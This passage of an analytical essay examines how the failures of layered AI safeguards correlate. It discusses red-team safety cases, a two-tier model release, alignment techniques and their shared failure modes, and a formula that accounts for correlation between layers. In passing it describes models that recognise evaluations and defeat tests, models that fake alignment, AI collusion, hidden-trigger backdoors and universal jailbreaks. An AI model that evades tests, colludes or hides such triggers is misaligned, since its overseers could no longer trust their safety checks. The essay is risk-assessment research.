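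Anthropic rates mitigation as "likely", rather than "somewhat likely", for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. These grades act like conditional probabilities. Multiplying an average chance of misalignment by an average chance of failed mitigation would ignore the possibility that both are higher in the same cases. Anthropic's lower grade for mitigating pervasive misalignment allows for some of that dependence without using a number.

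Errors can also be correlated across pieces of evidence. Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" grade with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of their behaviour. It rates misalignment "unlikely" on two of these arguments and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. The overall grade is stronger than any of the four, which makes sense only if the arguments are unlikely to be wrong together.

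Suppose each of the four arguments would wrongly reassure Anthropic about a misaligned model 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would do so together 0.8% of the time. But if one misaligned model in ten could recognise tests well enough to defeat every argument, the rate would be at least 10%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

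Anthropic deals with misuse partly by releasing one model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next release, with Mythos available to approved organisations doing beneficial work in those fields.

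This reduces the harm from false alarms without making any layer more accurate, since the researchers most likely to set off Fable's safeguards by accident can apply to use Mythos. It also creates a new common cause of failure, because an attacker who deceives the approval process faces weaker safeguards on every later request. Running both versions on the same harmful requests could help measure overlap by showing how often Fable's extra safeguards stop requests that Mythos answers.

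### A safety case that tests the stack as a whole

Most of Clymer and colleagues' argument does not require a correlation. They imagine a developer whose safeguards include refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans. The developer has to show that these safeguards keep the risk from one kind of misuse below a threshold.

The developer pays skilled people, known as a red team, to attack the classifiers and the model's refusals together and get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The result for each member is a curve showing how many requests they got answered within a given time. If the layers share a blind spot, a member who finds it will get past them all at once and their curve will rise sooner, so the results reflect the overlap even though nobody calculates it.

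An *uplift model* then turns time into risk. Let $r$ be the number of harmful requests an attacker needs answered, $Q$ the number they would make per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ the extra days needed to get around the safeguards. If $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the chances of success without and with safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

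In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer. With $a$ attempts a year, damage $D$ from each success, and $f_T(t)$ for the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying, the expected damage per year is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The developer subtracts the damage expected if the AI had never been released. What remains is the risk that the AI adds.

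For example, suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 40 days, the total is 60. Suppose that 60% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 15% for 60 days, and that anyone who gets all the answers succeeds. The safeguards then prevent three quarters of the successes. If the layers shared a blind spot that the red team could find in 10 days, the total would fall to 30 days. More attackers would persist that long, so the estimated risk would rise.

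### Where the safety case still needs assumptions

The red team tests all the safeguards together except account bans. If the developer really banned the team's members, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get around a ban to their scores. A separate red team measures that time.

This keeps one important link between the layers. An attacker whose requests don't trigger the classifiers also avoids bans. The main test captures this by counting how many bans each person would have received. But it treats each ban as the same setback for everyone, although people who are good at jailbreaking may also be good at opening new accounts.

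Suppose half of all attackers are skilled. They spend 20 hours getting around the other safeguards and two hours getting past each of four bans, for a total of 28 hours. The rest spend 14 hours on each ban. If the developer uses the average of eight hours per ban, it will estimate that skilled attackers need 52 hours. If attackers give up after 40 hours, the developer will therefore estimate that none succeed, when all the skilled ones would. Clymer and colleagues reduce this danger by requiring a competent, well-paid red team for the ban test as well. A developer could reduce it further by using the best testers' time instead of the average.

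Clymer and colleagues also assume that misuse attempts are independent. This assumption is about attackers rather than layers, and the expected damage doesn't depend on it. Ten attempts that each have a 1% chance of success produce 0.1 successes on average, whether or not they are independent. Independence does affect how the successes are distributed. Ten independent attempts have a 9.6% chance of at least one success, while ten that all depend on the same jailbreak have a 1% chance of all succeeding.

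A worst-case simulation covers shared failure of the safeguards themselves. It assumes that someone releases a universal jailbreak and the AI then behaves as though it had no safeguards. With the example figures, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. The developer has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month.

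This avoids the question of correlation by assuming the worst case. It works if causing harm takes much longer than the developer takes to respond. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Their model doesn't include harmless requests that the safeguards block, so it can't show whether a stack would be tolerable to use.

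### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai address shared failures more directly than the other three documents. They circulated the paper in October 2025 and published it in July 2026. It covers *alignment* techniques, which aim to make an AI system behave as people intend:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
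- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those people with an AI that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a more capable model on guidance from a less capable supervisor.
- AI debate has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
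- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions but would not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then trains stronger AIs on the combined results.

Dung and Mai define a *failure mode* as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They use argument rather than experiment to judge which of seven failure modes apply to each technique.

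| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in development to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
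| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalize from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The techniques that are easiest to adopt share the most failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six, and RLHF has five of them. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three techniques would be very risky. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because dangerous generalization is the only failure mode that clearly affects both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on whether the two can work together.

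Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair in the table with no failure mode in common even if every "unclear" counts as a failure. But this pair may not be usable soon. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have little reason to build it. They suggest that publicly funded projects might build it instead.

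Their discussion is sometimes less favourable than their table. They warn that AIs trained by iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, although in the table they rule out both for this technique. They also conclude that extreme capabilities are a failure mode for Scientist AI, but mark this as unclear in the table. These differences don't affect the overlap among RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, which is the best-supported part of the analysis.

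Some experimental evidence also suggests that standard techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. RLHF, training on good answers, and training against attacks could all leave the trigger in place.

### From $10^{-10}$ to 0.1

Dung and Mai consider a developer who uses ten techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, the same as for one technique.

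Nearly all of that range depends on rare shared causes of failure. Even a one-in-a-million chance of something that defeats all ten techniques would make harm 10,000 times as likely as it would be if the techniques failed independently.

Dung and Mai also consider a single technique with a 0.01 chance of failing. Ten weak techniques together would be far safer if their failures were independent. But by the beta-factor formula, the two options are equally safe if a tenth of each weak technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, and the single technique is safer if the share is larger.

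The example treats every technique as redundant, meaning that any one of them would be enough to keep the system safe. If the ten were instead a chain of stages that all had to work, independent failures would give a 65% chance of harm and perfectly correlated failures 10%, so correlation would lower the risk. Li's theorem establishes this contrast between chains and redundant systems in general.

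Redundancy may not be the right description of training techniques. A monitor can catch a harmful answer after the model has failed to refuse. But RLHF and representation engineering both change the same model, and neither provides a check on the other if that model fails. Later training can also undo the effects of earlier training. Dung and Mai note that some of the techniques may be incompatible.

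They deliberately leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, and suggest these could be valuable layers because they work so differently. Their table therefore covers few of the safeguards in a deployed stack like OpenAI's, and none of the escalation chains.

We also can't work out how often two techniques fail together just from knowing that they share a failure mode. Suppose a condition arises 10% of the time, and two techniques fail independently of each other whether or not it arises. Without the condition, each fails 1% of the time. If each fails half the time when the condition arises, both fail about 2.5% of the time overall. If each fails only a tenth of the time when it arises, both fail about 0.1% of the time overall, but Dung and Mai's table would look the same in both cases.

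Those probabilities would be hard to measure. The 0.1 in Dung and Mai's example is the chance that a technique fails to make an advanced AI safe at all. Developers may observe that outcome only once, whereas they can measure a classifier's miss rate over many inputs. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and present it as a demonstration that this kind of reasoning is possible.

They also conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails alongside the others. This is right under the any-flag rule. Suppose the existing layer fails 10% of the time. Adding a layer that fails 5% of the time, always together with the existing one, leaves a joint failure rate of 5%. Adding a layer that fails independently 40% of the time leaves a joint failure rate of 4%. In a chain, however, the first new layer would be far better, since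 the chain would fail 10% of the time with it and 46% with the second.

### A formula that includes correlation

*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, does include correlation in its calculations. It has seven layers, three of which depend on understanding the meaning of a conversation. An attack that fools one of those three may well fool the others. To allow for this, the paper replaces the simple product of the layers' miss rates with

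$$P_{\text{correlated}}=P_{\text{independent}}^{\,1-\rho}\times P_{\text{worst layer}}^{\,\rho}$$

This is the independent miss rate when $\rho$ is 0, the miss rate of the worst layer when $\rho$ is 1, and a mixture of the two for values in between. Including $\rho$ improves on assuming independence because readers can see how the result changes as the layers become more alike.

But $\rho$ is not the error correlation $r$, and treating it as $r$ would make a stack look much safer than it is. For two layers with the same miss rate $p$, the formula simplifies to $p^{2-\rho}$. The next table compares this with the exact identity, using 0.3 for both $\rho$ and $r$.

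| Each layer misses | Independent errors | *CivicShield* formula | Exact joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.61% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.31% |

With seven layers, the formula's estimate can be about 300 times too low. Suppose each layer misses 64% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 4% of the rest, and the layers' errors are independent within each group. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall, and any two layers have an error correlation of 0.36. About 0.44% of attacks get past all seven layers, but the formula gives 0.0014% for that correlation.

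The formula can also be too pessimistic. If the "worst layer" is the one that misses the most, the formula predicts that a stack of two layers with miss rates of 2% and 10% will miss 10% when $\rho$ is 1. But if the stack flags whatever either layer flags, it can't miss more than the better layer, which misses 2%.

*CivicShield* also argues that its layers have little overlap because their methods come from five fields, including aviation safety and computational biology. That is a reason to test the layers together, but it can't replace the test, because the same attacks can still be hard for layers with different origins to stop, as the difficulty model predicts.

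### Is it reasonable to leave correlation out?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It treats the multiplication argument as a claim that people can calculate and, where independence fails, correct. The criticism fits the statements by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which recommend layers without estimating what any one of them adds, but "nobody" is too strong, because Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk for a whole stack.

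The qualitative reasons in these documents can be enough to justify adding a layer. Under the any-flag rule, an extra layer can't increase misses unless it changes what the other layers receive, so apart from considering cost and false alarms, a developer needs only some reason to think the layer will catch something new. But a qualitative reason can't support a claim that risk is below some level, because the same reason is compatible with very different joint miss rates.

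Plausible reasons for expecting independence have also often turned out to be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers software that AI models write, defend and test, describes a modern version of Knight and Leveson's experiment. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independence predicts. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

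Another reply is that the data don't exist. This is largely true for Dung and Mai's failure modes, since nobody can repeatedly test a technique on AI that doesn't exist yet. Shah and colleagues likewise expect early safety cases to rely mainly on qualitative evidence, and they think methods for turning attack tests into a clear numerical standard for release are underdeveloped.

Developers have less excuse for not modelling correlation between classifiers and monitors. A developer who already tests each component on the same items has the necessary data and only has to count the joint misses, as Yang did. Publishing the number of requests that got past every layer would help attackers much less than publishing the requests themselves.

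### When a test of the whole stack is enough

The best reply is that developers test the whole system. OpenAI does this as well as testing individual components, and Clymer and colleagues build their safety case on it. If enough representative attacks on the complete stack all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its miss rate. That limit holds however the layers' errors overlap and whichever rule each stage follows, because the test result already includes both effects.

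Testing a stack works only if the tested stack matches the one in use and the attacks are at least as good as real ones. Clymer and colleagues also require evidence that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. OpenAI made its tests more realistic after incidents with a new model that works on long tasks. It paused internal use of the model, rebuilt its safety system around layered defences and monitoring of whole tasks, and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

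Incidents are especially useful test items because they show what got past every layer in place at the time. However, they cover only failures that someone noticed, and the rebuilt stack may miss different ones.

The people or programs that carry out the test can have blind spots too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that if similar AI models build, defend and attack a system, their failures will be correlated. Suppose an automated red team can invent only one broad kind of attack, and the stack misses 0.1% of those. If a tenth of real attacks are of another kind, and the stack misses 5% of them, the true miss rate is about 0.6%, six times the rate measured in the test. So anyone who tests the whole stack doesn't need to know how the layers' errors correlate with each other, but still needs to ask whether the tester would miss the same attacks as the layers.

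A whole-stack result isn't enough in some other cases. Testing directly for a target as low as one success in a million attacks is impractical, so the developer still has to make an assumption about how much the layers' failures overlap. Tests with harmful requests also don't measure false alarms, which require a separate test with harmless requests.

The most common case may be a change to one layer. Suppose a refusal layer misses 20% of attacks, a monitor misses 10%, and in testing 6% get past both. The developer then replaces the monitor with one that misses 5%. The new joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, and the old test can't narrow that range if the developer recorded only whether each attack succeeded. With separate records for each layer, the developer could avoid a full retest, provided the attackers wouldn't have adapted to the new monitor.
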